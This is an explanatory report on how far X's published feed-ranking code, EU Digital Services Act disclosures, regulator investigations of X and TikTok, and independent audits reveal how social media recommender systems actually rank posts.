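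| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values used in production | The factor applied to posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III, interface only | A call to an outside service or model, and the kind of answer it returns | The component that attaches Grok's labels to a post |
| IV, opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts |

The reputation formula shows how much Class I allows. X first computes a raw score for each account from who follows whom, using PageRank, a method Google developed for ranking web pages. It then takes 130 + 5.21 × ln(raw score), rounds the result and keeps it between 0 and 100. Anyone can check that an account with a raw score of 0.0001 gets 82. Another rule in the same file lowers the reputation of accounts that follow many more people than follow them. Outsiders cannot work out how much a reputation of 82 matters, because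 in the 2025 system reputation affects the feed only as one of many inputs to a ranking model that X has not published.

### One reply's route to the screen

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the classes by following one candidate through the 2025 code. The candidate is a reply by a user who pays for X's blue checkmark, and the system is scoring it for someone who does not follow that user.

One component retrieves the reply by merging results from about 35 sources of posts by unfamiliar accounts. Settings outside the code decide which sources run and how much each contributes (Class II), and several of the sources query indexes that X has not released (Class III). Hard-coded rules (Class I) then require the reply to be less than 48 hours old, not a duplicate, and new to the viewer.

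Next the system annotates the reply with the author's checkmark, a similarity score between viewer and post, and Grok's labels if that feature is on. All of these come from outside services (Class III). A model called Navi, also outside the release, predicts 15 reactions, and the system adds them up using weights stored elsewhere.

The code then multiplies the reply's score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because it is a reply, leaving 0.5625 of the raw score. To match an original post from an account the viewer follows, the reply would need a raw score about 1.8 times as high. Both factors are defaults, so the real reduction may be larger, smaller or absent.

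Four filters, if X has switched them on, then remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, the system mixes the remaining posts with about twenty other modules, such as ads and suggested accounts, at hard-coded positions. One module, a video carousel, draws on a product whose code is missing altogether (Class IV).

An auditor can therefore completely reconstruct only an age limit, some routine steps and the layout of the page. Whether this reply ranks above the other candidates depends mostly on Navi and its weights.

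### Thirteen dead-ends and 36 false alarms

A dead-end is a point where running code depends on a model, list, service or setting that the auditor does not have. Bekavac and Mayer count 13. Four concern models and scores: Navi, an alternative ranking model called Phoenix that was off by default, the service that computes similarity of interests, and the job settings behind the reputation scores. Three concern Grok: how it produces its labels, how X defines them, and which topic each of its category scores refers to. Four are lists or products that X maintains elsewhere: the evergreen table, an index of evergreen videos, the source of the non-blue checkmarks, and the carousel's video product. The last two are the production values of the ranking weights and of the switches that turn components on.

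The weights are visible in the code but reveal little. All 30 are zero by default, and 22 can be set anywhere from −10,000 to 10,000, so the code does not show whether X rewards or penalises those reactions. An optional setting, off by default, changes the weights by a random amount for each user and day.

Checking which files the 2025 feed calls kept the list of dead-ends much shorter. X rebuilt the feed around a single pipeline in 2025 but left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository. These old files use 36 parameters that the release does not define, so their values could be mistaken for withheld ones. The July 2023 version defined all 36, and the 2025 feed never calls the files that use them. The 36 include the 17 weights of the 2023 ranking model and filters against posts linking to "competitor" sites. An auditor who skipped this check could have reported, in good faith, that X was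 secretly suppressing links to its rivals in 2025.

### Paid checkmarks, evergreen posts and political labels

Bekavac and Mayer thought three mechanisms in the 2025 code needed a closer look, because each could matter to users and the release does not show its effect.

The published code shows the history of paid verification most clearly. In March 2023 it multiplied the score of a post by a blue-check author by 4 for viewers who followed the author and by 2 for everyone else. It also exempted these posts from the usual rule that a post could be recommended to a stranger only if someone in the stranger's network had liked it or followed its author. By September 2025 these boosts were gone or remained only in code that no longer ran. But the checkmark was still an input to the ranking model, which could have learned to rank posts by checkmarked authors higher, lower or no differently. X's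 push notifications also still used recommendations from a 2023 service that puts blue-check authors first by default.

The code X published in 2023 boosted paying authors, but the 2025 code does not show whether X still does. Someone with access to the model could find out by scoring the same posts with the checkmark on and off. The answer would also be of legal interest, because the consumer organisation BEUC argues that posts boosted by a subscription may have to carry an advertising label. The European Commission's December 2025 fine on X concerned the checkmark's design, not its effect on ranking.

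X selects "evergreen" posts for extra routes into the feed. On the main route, they are still subject to the 48-hour limit, despite their name. The 2025 update added four retrieval channels for them, one of which looks for posts across national borders. All four were off by default and had names that suggest experiments, and the video channel ran only as a test whose results the system discarded. The channels may therefore have been a trial that X never adopted. If X did switch them on, a person or an automated system was choosing posts for extra reach by criteria that are not in the release.

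The most sensitive label was the political inclination that Grok assigned to posts, with values including left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is for metrics only and does not affect recommendations. Consistent with this, no filter, score adjustment or model input in the release uses it. However, the software can count the left, right and neutral posts it serves on each request and log the totals with the viewer's user ID. This logging was off by default. Over time, such a log would become a record of the political leanings of the posts each user was shown, and European law gives special protection to data about political opinions. The release does not show whether X uses the counts for advertising or profiling.

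### Labels without definitions

The 2023 code already used trained models for moderation, but of a kind auditors know how to examine. The abuse classifier had a published design and eight published categories, so a researcher who obtained its trained values could have tested which posts it classified as abusive. In the 2025 system, Grok supplied 13 annotations per post, including "spam", "low quality" and a score for "slop", which is low-effort machine-made content. The filters that act on these labels are easy to read. One removes posts labelled as spam, but the release never defines spam, so the code doesn't show which posts Grok would give that label.

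A label's name is weak evidence of the criteria for applying it. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Meta's AI agent Muse, which receives the explanation "safety blocklist" when it tries to open certain websites, including those of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. There may be a good reason to keep an AI agent off those sites, but it is unlikely to be safety in the ordinary sense.

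If X published the prompts, an auditor could see what X asked Grok to look for, but could not fully reproduce Grok's decisions. A conventional classifier gives the same answer to the same post every time, but a language model may not. X's system labels each post once and uses that stored label for every viewer, but an auditor who reran the prompt might get a different label. To check how X treated a particular post, the auditor needs the stored label as well as the prompt and the model. With a large sample of stored labels, the auditor could also measure how often Grok mislabels legitimate posts and whose posts it mislabels.

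The rewritten repository relies more on such labels. The May 2026 release includes Grox, a service that detects spam, sorts posts into categories and enforces policies. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous inventory of the August release, reports that X still withheld the actual prompts and had replaced several severity cutoffs with the placeholder 9.99.

In November, X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. Mick's thread on the early December release, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, quotes X's description of one label: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post". At August's weights, a post with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply would score 0.17 from those two reactions without the label and 0.02 with it. Mick thinks the penalty is probably live but could not confirm it, because the final switch is not in the public code.

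### The rewrite and its weights

Phoenix, the alternative that was off by default in the old repository, became the ranking model in the 2026 system. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and X adapted it from Grok. It takes the user's history of likes, replies and other actions, together with the candidate posts, and predicts the user's reaction to each post. The model cannot compare candidates with one another, so a post's score does not depend on the other posts in the batch, and X can store the score and reuse it a little later.

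X (2026) writes in the README that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The small model that it published in May represents each item as a list of 256 numbers and has two layers with four attention heads each. Anyone can run this model, but it is a fixed and much smaller version of the production model. Zhu ran it on 537,000 sports posts and compared the ranking with a real feed. *I Ran X's Open-Source Algorithm and Found 7 Variables Creators Can Control* reports a rank correlation of −0.10, about as good as guessing. This result is weak evidence about X's honesty, because the test combined the small model with demonstration weights that X never presented as the real ones.

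Published counts of the predicted reactions differ. The README lists 15. The codepointer newsletter's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* counts 18 probabilities and one continuous value in the early 2026 code, and helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* counts 19 predictions in the May release. The README's count is lower partly because it has one entry for sharing, while the code has separate predictions for sharing in general, by direct message and by copied link. For August, the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives about sixty predictions, but Mick counts only 31 scores in December. These figures are hard to reconcile, unless Mick left out predictions that have no weight.

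The weights were missing until 13 August. In the table below, the 2023 values come from *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) and helloai, the August values from *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), and the early December values from Mick. A dash means that these sources give no figure.

| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
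| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | – | – |
| Sharing by copied link | – | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | – | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block | – | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute | – | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 | −234 |

Helloai attributes the 2023 figures to a leaked file, but at least some of them, the weights for replies, were in the README that Twitter published.

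Within a day of the August release, people were claiming that a single report cancels 468 likes. They had divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5. On 14 August X's developers added a comment to the code to correct this. The formula multiplies each weight by the probability that this particular viewer will react in that way, and does not count reports that other people have made. X also says that the average probability of a report is less than a thousandth of that of a like, which would mean that on an average post the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. Organised reporting could still do harm, because reports may influence moderation or the next version of the model.

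The reply weight fell from 13.5 in 2023 to 5.0 in 2026, or from 27 times the weight of a like to 10 times. Li and Gao describe this as a cut, but the two weights multiply the predictions of different models. If Phoenix gives higher reply probabilities than the 2023 model did, replies may matter as much as before. X also adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts by people who follow the viewer and whom the viewer follows, which brings it to 20, higher than in 2023. X published no production weights in the intervening releases, so the change could have happened at any time in those three years, in one step or in many.

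The two invented posts from the first section show how much the negative weights matter. Suppose both authors are mutual follows, so the reply weight is 20, and "see less" means "not interested". At August's weights, the holiday photo scores 0.05 + 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.21, and the political argument scores 0.02 + 0.60 − 0.43 = 0.19. With Mick's December values for likes and "not interested", the photo stays at about 0.21, but the argument drops to 0.07. Mick lists four increases in the "not interested" penalty between August and early December.

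The August code also shows that the "purely AI" description is only partly accurate. Phoenix makes the predictions, but hand-written rules then adjust the scores. Scores for further posts by the same author are cut to 62.5%, then 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. One post by a little-known author can be moved up to around fifteenth place. The code still multiplies the scores of posts from unfamiliar accounts by 0.75, and now does the same to replies and reposts from followed accounts. These rules don't contradict the README, which says only that *most* heuristics were removed, but they do mean that staff at X still decide a good deal about the order of the feed by choosing the numbers.

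Code can also record intentions, which is unusual for outside evidence. For instance, the August release contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, and a comment above it quotes the law that X meant to comply with. X also fully documented the purpose and design of the bonus for mutual follows.

### What X and its critics make of the releases

X says the public can now inspect the feed and help to build it. Keith Coleman, its vice-president of product, told TechCrunch in August that people can see the systems that rank posts and filter out rule-breaking content, and can run some of them outside the company. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes his hope that the algorithm might be "not just visible to the public, but also, like, by the public", since X's engineers would consider changes that outsiders propose. X had already made a similar invitation in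 the README of its earlier repository.

X also introduced "Under the Hood", a tool that lets some users download summary statistics on the labels X applied to their account and posts over the past month. It shows them a little of how the system operates in practice, beyond how it is implemented in code. If they suddenly lose their audience, they can check for a spam label, but they can't find out why Grok or another classifier applied it.

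X can reasonably withhold some details. If it published every spam threshold, spammers would adjust their posts to stay just below them. People who want more reach already take a keen interest in the weights, and Mick's thread ends with long lists of what "the algorithm likes". Bekavac and Mayer accept that trade secrets and security will always limit disclosure. They object that the omissions affect the components that determine most of what people see, and that outsiders cannot judge whether secrecy is justified in a given case.

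Wiedemann, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, thinks the rewritten version is less transparent than it appears, because a transformer now controls the selection. In the 2023 code, anyone could read the number 4 beside the blue checkmark. If Phoenix has picked up a similar preference from users' behaviour, the preference is spread across the model's learned values, and only someone who can test the model will find it.

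The published code has nonetheless made some new research possible. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 system, calibrated it on posts about the 2024 US election and simulated how posts linking to low-credibility sites would spread under different scoring rules. Changing the weights helped little and sometimes made matters worse. Replies made up 33% of the engagement with low-credibility posts, compared with 46% for posts linking to credible sites, but even if replies are given more weight, a post with enough likes and reposts can still make up for the replies it lacks, because the formula adds the weighted scores together. A rule that held back any post without a minimum of predicted replies and quotes did reduce the exposure of low-credibility posts. These results come from a reconstruction, with a ranking model that Li and Gao had to train themselves, but the additive formula central to their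 argument is X's own, and the company kept it in the 2026 rewrite.

### Which dead-ends remain

Bekavac and Mayer did not examine the rewritten repository, which appeared after they had begun. Comparing their 13 dead-ends with the accounts of the 2026 releases gives a rough idea of what X has disclosed since.

| Dead-end in the September 2025 release | Position after the 2026 releases |
|---|---|
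| Values of the ranking weights | Published, though some settings still vary between experiment groups |
| Phoenix | Design, training code and a miniature version published; production model withheld |
| Navi | Never published, but apparently no longer in use |
| Service for similarity of interests | Code for the underlying method added in August |
| How Grok produces its labels | Code of the labelling service published; prompts withheld |
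| Definitions of Grok's labels | Many safety labels named; their criteria depend on the withheld prompts |
| Switches that turn components on | Many published; at least one in the ranking is not |

The biggest gain is in the weights, which moved from Class II to close to Class I. It is unclear from the published accounts of the new code whether the other six dead-ends remain: the reputation settings, the topic codes, the two evergreen lists, the non-blue checkmarks and the carousel's video product. Some may have disappeared with the old pipeline. The new pipeline will also have its own dead-ends, such as the ad auction. *What's missing* lists the auction among the omissions, although Musk had promised in January to publish the code that selects ads.

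In the 2025 code, the sample reply reached the ranking stage and kept 0.5625 of its score. By December 2026, according to Mick, the "For You" feed accepted posts from accounts the viewer does not follow only if they were original posts, so the reply would not have become a candidate. Mick's analysis and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* both used an AI model to help read the code. Neither tied each claim to an archived version. Bekavac and Mayer did, so the other two sets of findings deserve somewhat less confidence.

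Musk promised much more in July 2026. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that X would publish its entire codebase after a security review and would invite third parties to check that the live system matches the public code. Outsiders cannot make that comparison from a repository alone, and the August release, though large, did not include what they would need to make it.

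## Public disclosures, risk assessments and regulators' powers

X decides what to publish about its feed, but the DSA requires some disclosures from every very large online platform, meaning one that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These disclosures are much less detailed than X's code, but they cover all the large platforms, and the Commission can demand far more in private. The Commission, the EU's executive, is the main supervisor of these platforms. It shares some powers with the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where a platform has its EU base.

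### What platforms must tell their users

Article 27 applies to almost all online platforms with a recommender system. Under the Council of the EU's 2022 text of the law, a platform must set out the "main parameters" of its recommender in its terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options users have to change them. It must name the most significant criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance, but it does not have to give any numbers.

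Meta's public description of the *Instagram Feed AI system* is a fairly detailed text of this kind. On the scoring formula, readers learn that Instagram scores posts and roughly how many, but not the weight of a like or a reply, the multipliers that Instagram applies afterwards, or which experiment group they are in.

The weights can decide the order of the feed, as the two invented posts from the first section show. Suppose a platform writes that it predicts likes and replies, and that a reply counts for more. That statement is true at any reply weight above 1. At a weight of 2, the holiday photo ranks first, with a score of 0.10 against −0.10 for the political argument. At a weight of 100, the argument ranks first, with 2.84 against 1.08. Facebook could have kept a similar statement about reshares unchanged while it cut their weight from 30 to 1.5.

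There are good reasons to leave the numbers out, since they would soon be out of date and few users could use them. But without them, it is very hard to refute an Article 27 text by looking at a feed. A company may also leave out whole practices. TikTok, for example, could argue that manual promotion is not a "main parameter" if it affects only 0.002% of videos.

If a platform offers several ways of ordering the feed, users must be able to switch between them at any time, from the part of the service where the feed appears. Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that does not rely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate things like someone's interests or behaviour. The law does not specify what the alternative feed should contain or require it to be the default.

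Article 38 applies to the software itself, so outsiders can partly check compliance. They can give two accounts different viewing histories, select the option that doesn't use profiling on both, and compare what appears. This test doesn't show how the personalised feed works.

### Risk assessments and their public versions

Very large platforms must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must also do so before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 34 lists four groups of risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must consider how their recommenders influence these risks. Article 35 requires "reasonable,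 proportionate and effective" measures against them, which may include testing and changing the recommender.

The company must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request. Under Article 42, it must also publish the results of the assessment and a list of its measures within three months of receiving its annual independent audit report. It may leave confidential information out of the public version, along with anything that could weaken the service's security, undermine public security or harm users. Regulators receive the complete text and the company's reasons for the removals.

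Publication can wait for the audit, so the public may read about a system that has since changed a good deal. Instagram's engineers launch more than ten new models a week, or over 500 between one annual assessment and the next.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) analyses how TikTok's 2025 report deals with "Concentrated Content", the company's term for runs of similar videos. In the report, TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing can harm their well-being even when every video complies with its rules. It rates the severity of its "Online Engagement Risks" as medium-high, their probability as likely, and the risk remaining after its safeguards as medium.

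These ratings cover a whole category, which also includes spending too long on the app and comparing oneself with others, so readers cannot tell how TikTok rated runs of similar videos alone. Isola also finds little information on what TikTok recommends after a first video on a sensitive theme, such as how often similar ones follow or whether they become more extreme.

TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which are meant to break up such runs. TikTok does not disclose how much repetition the models allow, saying only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". To support the medium rating, it cites its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion deals with videos that do not break the rules, so the number of removals is no evidence that it works. TikTok may have better evidence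 internally, but the published report gives no reason to think that the models change what people see.

### What only a regulator can demand

Under Article 40(3) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the Commission or the national coordinator can require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. Recital 96, part of the law's explanatory preamble, mentions data on the accuracy, functioning and testing of such systems. The power to ask about testing may be the most useful, because platforms constantly run experiments and may already have measured how a ranking change affected users. Facebook's tests of "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), for example, became public only through a leak. Article 40 also gives researchers access to some data, under separate conditions.

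An explanation is still the company's own account of its system, but the Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual worldwide turnover for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information. Under Article 67, it can demand information from the platform and from others who may have it, including the platform's auditors. If it makes the demand by formal decision, it can also impose daily penalties until the company complies. Under Article 68, it can interview people who consent.

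Articles 69 and 72 of the DSA give the Commission stronger powers. Its inspectors can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and require access to its IT systems and algorithms. Without visiting, the Commission can order access to databases and algorithms, appoint outside experts to help, and require the company to retain documents. A regulator with these powers could in principle read the reply weight in the production system, find out which experiment group a user belonged to and look up what that user saw, provided the company had kept the records. The DSA does not expressly mention ordering a platform to run a new experiment on its users, though Article 72 is broadly worded.

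| Instrument | Level it can reach | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Main parameters (Article 27) | Stated behaviour, mostly about implementation | Anyone |
| Feed without profiling (Article 38) | Implemented behaviour, for that option only | Any user who tries it |
| Risk assessment and mitigation (Articles 34, 35 and 42) | Stated behaviour, including the company's account of its aims and of what the feed does | Regulators in full; the public later, with redactions |
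| Explanations (Article 40(3)) | Intended and implemented behaviour, as the company describes them | Regulators |
| Information and interviews (Articles 67 and 68) | Intended behaviour, and operating behaviour if the company has measured it | The Commission |
| Inspections and access to algorithms (Articles 69 and 72) | Implemented behaviour, and operating behaviour if the records exist | The Commission and its experts |

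The public learns little of what the Commission finds by these means. Officials and experts have a duty of professional secrecy. The Commission must publish its final decisions, while protecting confidential information, but it does not have to publish its preliminary findings in full. During a case, the platform has a right to see the evidence in the Commission's file, with some exceptions, but outside researchers cannot see it.

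### The Commission's demands to X

X has been under investigation since December 2023. On 17 January 2025 the European Commission made three demands about X's recommender. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued additional investigatory measures regarding X's recommender system*, X had until 15 February to provide detailed documentation on how the system suggests content. JURIST's *European Commission requests information from X under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that this request covered changes to the algorithm, and that X also had to preserve information about any future changes until the end of 2025. The third demand was for access to some of X's commercial APIs, which let other companies' software query the platform.

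The Commission was looking into recent changes to X's algorithm and the prominence of certain accounts (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms*). The reports about Musk's posts had raised the question of prominence two years earlier, and internal documents might answer it.

By Musk's account, the feed became "purely AI" in November 2025, so the retention order should also have obliged X to keep its internal records of that change.

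On 26 January 2026, six days after X published its rewritten code, the Commission extended the inquiry. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the extension alongside a separate investigation into Grok's functions on X. The announcement was not a finding against X. Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* reports that the extended inquiry covers all systemic risks of the recommender, including those of the switch to a system based on Grok. If that switch was likely to have a critical impact on those risks, X had to assess them before making it. Investigators could use a dated document to check whether X did so, even if they couldn't explain how the new model ranks a single post.

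### TikTok and the "rabbit hole effect"

The case against TikTok has gone further. The proceedings began on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online, and the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026.

The first, on 6 February, concerned addictive design, by which the European Commission meant infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the Commission alleges that TikTok's risk assessment disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considers TikTok's safeguards too weak, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

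The allegation about the assessment is fairly easy to check by reading the full text to see whether it considers night-time use. It is harder to establish that the design makes people use the app compulsively. In its public summary, the Commission cites research that constant rewards "may" lead to compulsive behaviour, and it does not try to separate the recommender's contribution from that of autoplay or notifications. The Commission also drew on TikTok's internal data, which could contain stronger evidence.

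The second set, in July, was about minors' accounts. Among other things, the European Commission objected to a setting that lets TikTok recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any other user through the For You feed. This was a much simpler complaint, about a rule TikTok had built into its software.

The findings of 6 November concern the recommender itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission alleges that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day". They believe that the harm comes from repetition and that removing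 individual videos would not solve the problem.

The Commission accepts that TikTok had identified some of these risks, but says the company failed to analyse them properly or set adequate safeguards. According to Martin, the Commission considers dispersion ineffective, and found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "Not interested" button stops working after a while. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) reports that the Commission also thinks TikTok prioritises viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

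Pressing "not interested" can fail to change which videos rank highest even if no rule puts other signals above it. Suppose that in a weighted sum, watching to the end has a weight of 1 and "not interested" has a weight of −20. A dieting video with a 60% chance of the first and a 1% chance of the second scores 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. The user then presses the button on a similar video, and the model doubles its estimate of a second rejection to 2%. The dieting video's score falls to 0.20, but it still ranks first if the next-best video scores 0.15. TikTok's real weights are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether something like this is happening or whether the button has a separate fault.

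The button worked better than skipping in most of Kaplan and colleagues' runs, which is some reason for caution about the Commission's view of it. But they did not test videos about sadness or body image, and the Commission may well have found a weaker effect for those.

Outsiders cannot compare the two tests properly, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. Officials told journalists that they had spent two and a half years building their investigative tools. They could use TikTok's own files and figures, and specialists in mental health and system design helped them study about 20,000 videos, as many as someone watching 200 a day would see in 100 days. Whether that is enough videos depends on how the investigators chose them and how many accounts they used, neither of which is public.

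One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is reasonable for the charge itself, because Article 35 requires effective measures, and an investigator can measure whether runs of similar videos continue without knowing why. But TikTok may hold better evidence internally. Martin recalls a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which found that TikTok had excluded a control group of about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The control group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022 at the age of 16. TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

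A statement that TikTok protected its users from such streams would have been false for anyone in that group, even if it was true for everyone else. The same experiment could also show how well the protection worked, if TikTok recorded what both groups saw.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, improve its controls and test the algorithm regularly. It would be hard to confirm from feeds alone that TikTok had stopped using viewing time. People tend to like and share the videos they watch to the end, so a system without that signal might recommend much the same things. To be sure, the Commission would probably need access to the algorithms, which its officials did without in this investigation.

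TikTok rejects the November findings. The Express Tribune's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes TikTok's reply that the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate" and "distort our platform's architecture". The company also says it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. Its remark about architecture suggests that it disputes both the Commission's account of how the system works and its judgement of the effects.

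None of the three sets of findings is final. TikTok can examine the file and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. The Commission can then close the case, accept binding commitments from TikTok, or issue a decision with a fine of up to 6% of TikTok's worldwide annual turnover. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule.

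### The United Kingdom, the United States and China

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has powers similar to the Commission's under the Online Safety Act 2023. It can demand information, enter premises and commission a report from an outside expert. It can also compel people to attend an interview, whereas the Commission needs their consent. The Act states more explicitly than the DSA that the regulator can require a company to demonstrate its algorithms in real time, or to perform a test the regulator specifies, while officials watch remotely. This could give Ofcom direct evidence of implemented behaviour and at least a sample of operating behaviour. Services that children are likely to use must assess how their algorithms affect children's exposure to harmful content. Most of what Ofcom gathers stays confidential.

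The United States has no general equivalent of the DSA and relies mainly on consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its users, for instance by misdescribing its feed. It can also order companies to file special reports on their practices, whether or not it suspects a breach. These orders can cover any of the three levels, but the public usually sees only a summary of the replies. Some states also restrict personalised feeds for minors, and companies have challenged several of these laws in court.

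Much of the remaining American evidence comes from lawsuits, where the parties can obtain internal documents, some of which later become public. A settlement can end a case before that happens. TikTok recently settled a case in Alabama, and European officials told Martin that the terms do "not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own findings. Congress can also question companies, as senators did in August 2026 when they demanded answers from TikTok about Nasca's death.

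China regulates recommenders more directly, covering what they promote as well as what companies disclose about them. Its rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, require companies to tell users that they use such algorithms and to publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. Companies must also let users switch the recommendations off or choose ones that do not target their personal characteristics. These duties resemble Articles 27 and 38 of the DSA, but the Chinese rules also require companies to promote "mainstream" values.

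Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and submit a self-assessment. Officials can inspect a service and require the company to provide data and technical support, so they may be able to examine both how the system is implemented and how it behaves in operation. The public can see a short register entry with the company's own description of its algorithm.

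## Annual independent audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the DSA requires private auditors to audit every very large platform at least once a year, but the platform chooses the auditor and pays for the work. This resembles the auditing of company accounts, and largely the same firms do it. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025).

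The Digital Services Act (DSA), as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires auditors to be independent of the platform. They may not sell it other services related to the audited matters from 12 months before the audit until 12 months after it, their fee cannot depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Auditors must also have expertise in risk management and the technical competence for the job. They must assess compliance with every duty in the DSA's third chapter, which covers recommender systems, systemic risks, complaints, advertising and the protection of minors.

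### What auditors may see and what they report

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the platform to give the auditor, before the audit starts, a description of its internal controls, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and an explanation of the relevant algorithms and how they interact. The auditor can then request any data the audit needs, including personal data, and access to staff, premises, IT systems and testing environments. The preamble mentions interviews with engineers, the study of logs, and tests on the live system. Any samples the auditor uses must represent the whole audit period and take account of personalisation.

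An auditor could use these rights to examine production settings and records of individual feeds, much as the Commission's inspectors can. Few others outside the company can demand this much access. But auditors only have to test the algorithms themselves if they have reasonable doubts or consider it necessary. In every audit, they must test the platform's internal controls and analyse evidence of compliance.

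For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion with "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence. "Positive" means the platform complied, and "negative" means it did not. "Positive with comments" means the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or suggests minor improvements. An auditor who cannot reach this level of confidence must explain why. The overall opinion is negative if any conclusion is negative.

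The platform then has one month to respond to any recommendations in an implementation report, and must give reasons for those it rejects. As with the risk assessments, regulators receive the full documents and the public gets a redacted version. According to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the public version follows three months after the audit.

### Five ways of gathering evidence

The auditors worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard for examining things other than past financial accounts. *Beyond the Checkbox* lists five techniques that the standard takes from financial auditing. They are easiest to compare on one hypothetical task, checking a switch that is supposed to turn off profiling.

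| Technique | What the auditor does | Applied to the switch | What the result is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks people who should know | Asks an engineer what the switch does | Stated behaviour |
| Confirmation | Asks a third party to corroborate | Asks an outside contractor whether the switch is active | Stated behaviour, from another source |
| Inspection | Examines records, code or settings | Reads the code behind the switch | Implemented behaviour, if this is the code that runs |
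| Observation | Watches someone else do it | Watches an engineer flip the switch and load a feed | Operating behaviour, in that demonstration |
| Re-performance | Does it independently | Flips the switch on its own accounts and compares the feeds | Operating behaviour, for those accounts on that day |

Auditors can use these techniques to test the company's controls or the outcome. For example, a platform may require staff to compare each new ranking model with the public description before launch. In control-based testing, the auditor checks that staff follow this rule consistently, and then relies on it. In substantive testing, the auditor compares the models with the description directly. Control-based testing is attractive for a system that changes often, because one sound procedure covers every launch.

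### How auditors tested users' control over their feeds

*Beyond the Checkbox*, by Sara Solarova and three colleagues, compares the public first-round audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which total about 180 pages. The team chose three duties that need technical checking: giving users options over their recommendations, not profiling minors for advertising, and not targeting ads by sensitive data such as health. For each of the 12 combinations of platform and duty, they recorded the auditor's methods, evidence, admitted limits and conclusion. They could not check whether the auditors had done the work they described.

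The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Peter Chapman, 2025) compares the same round of audits across more platforms, but only on recommender duties. The table combines the two analyses.

| Platform | Auditor | Reported test of users' options |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options; read code and documentation |
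| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Found that the option was available and easy to reach |
| Pinterest | EY | Read code and documentation to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters |
| Snapchat | EY | Read the production code behind the preference setting |
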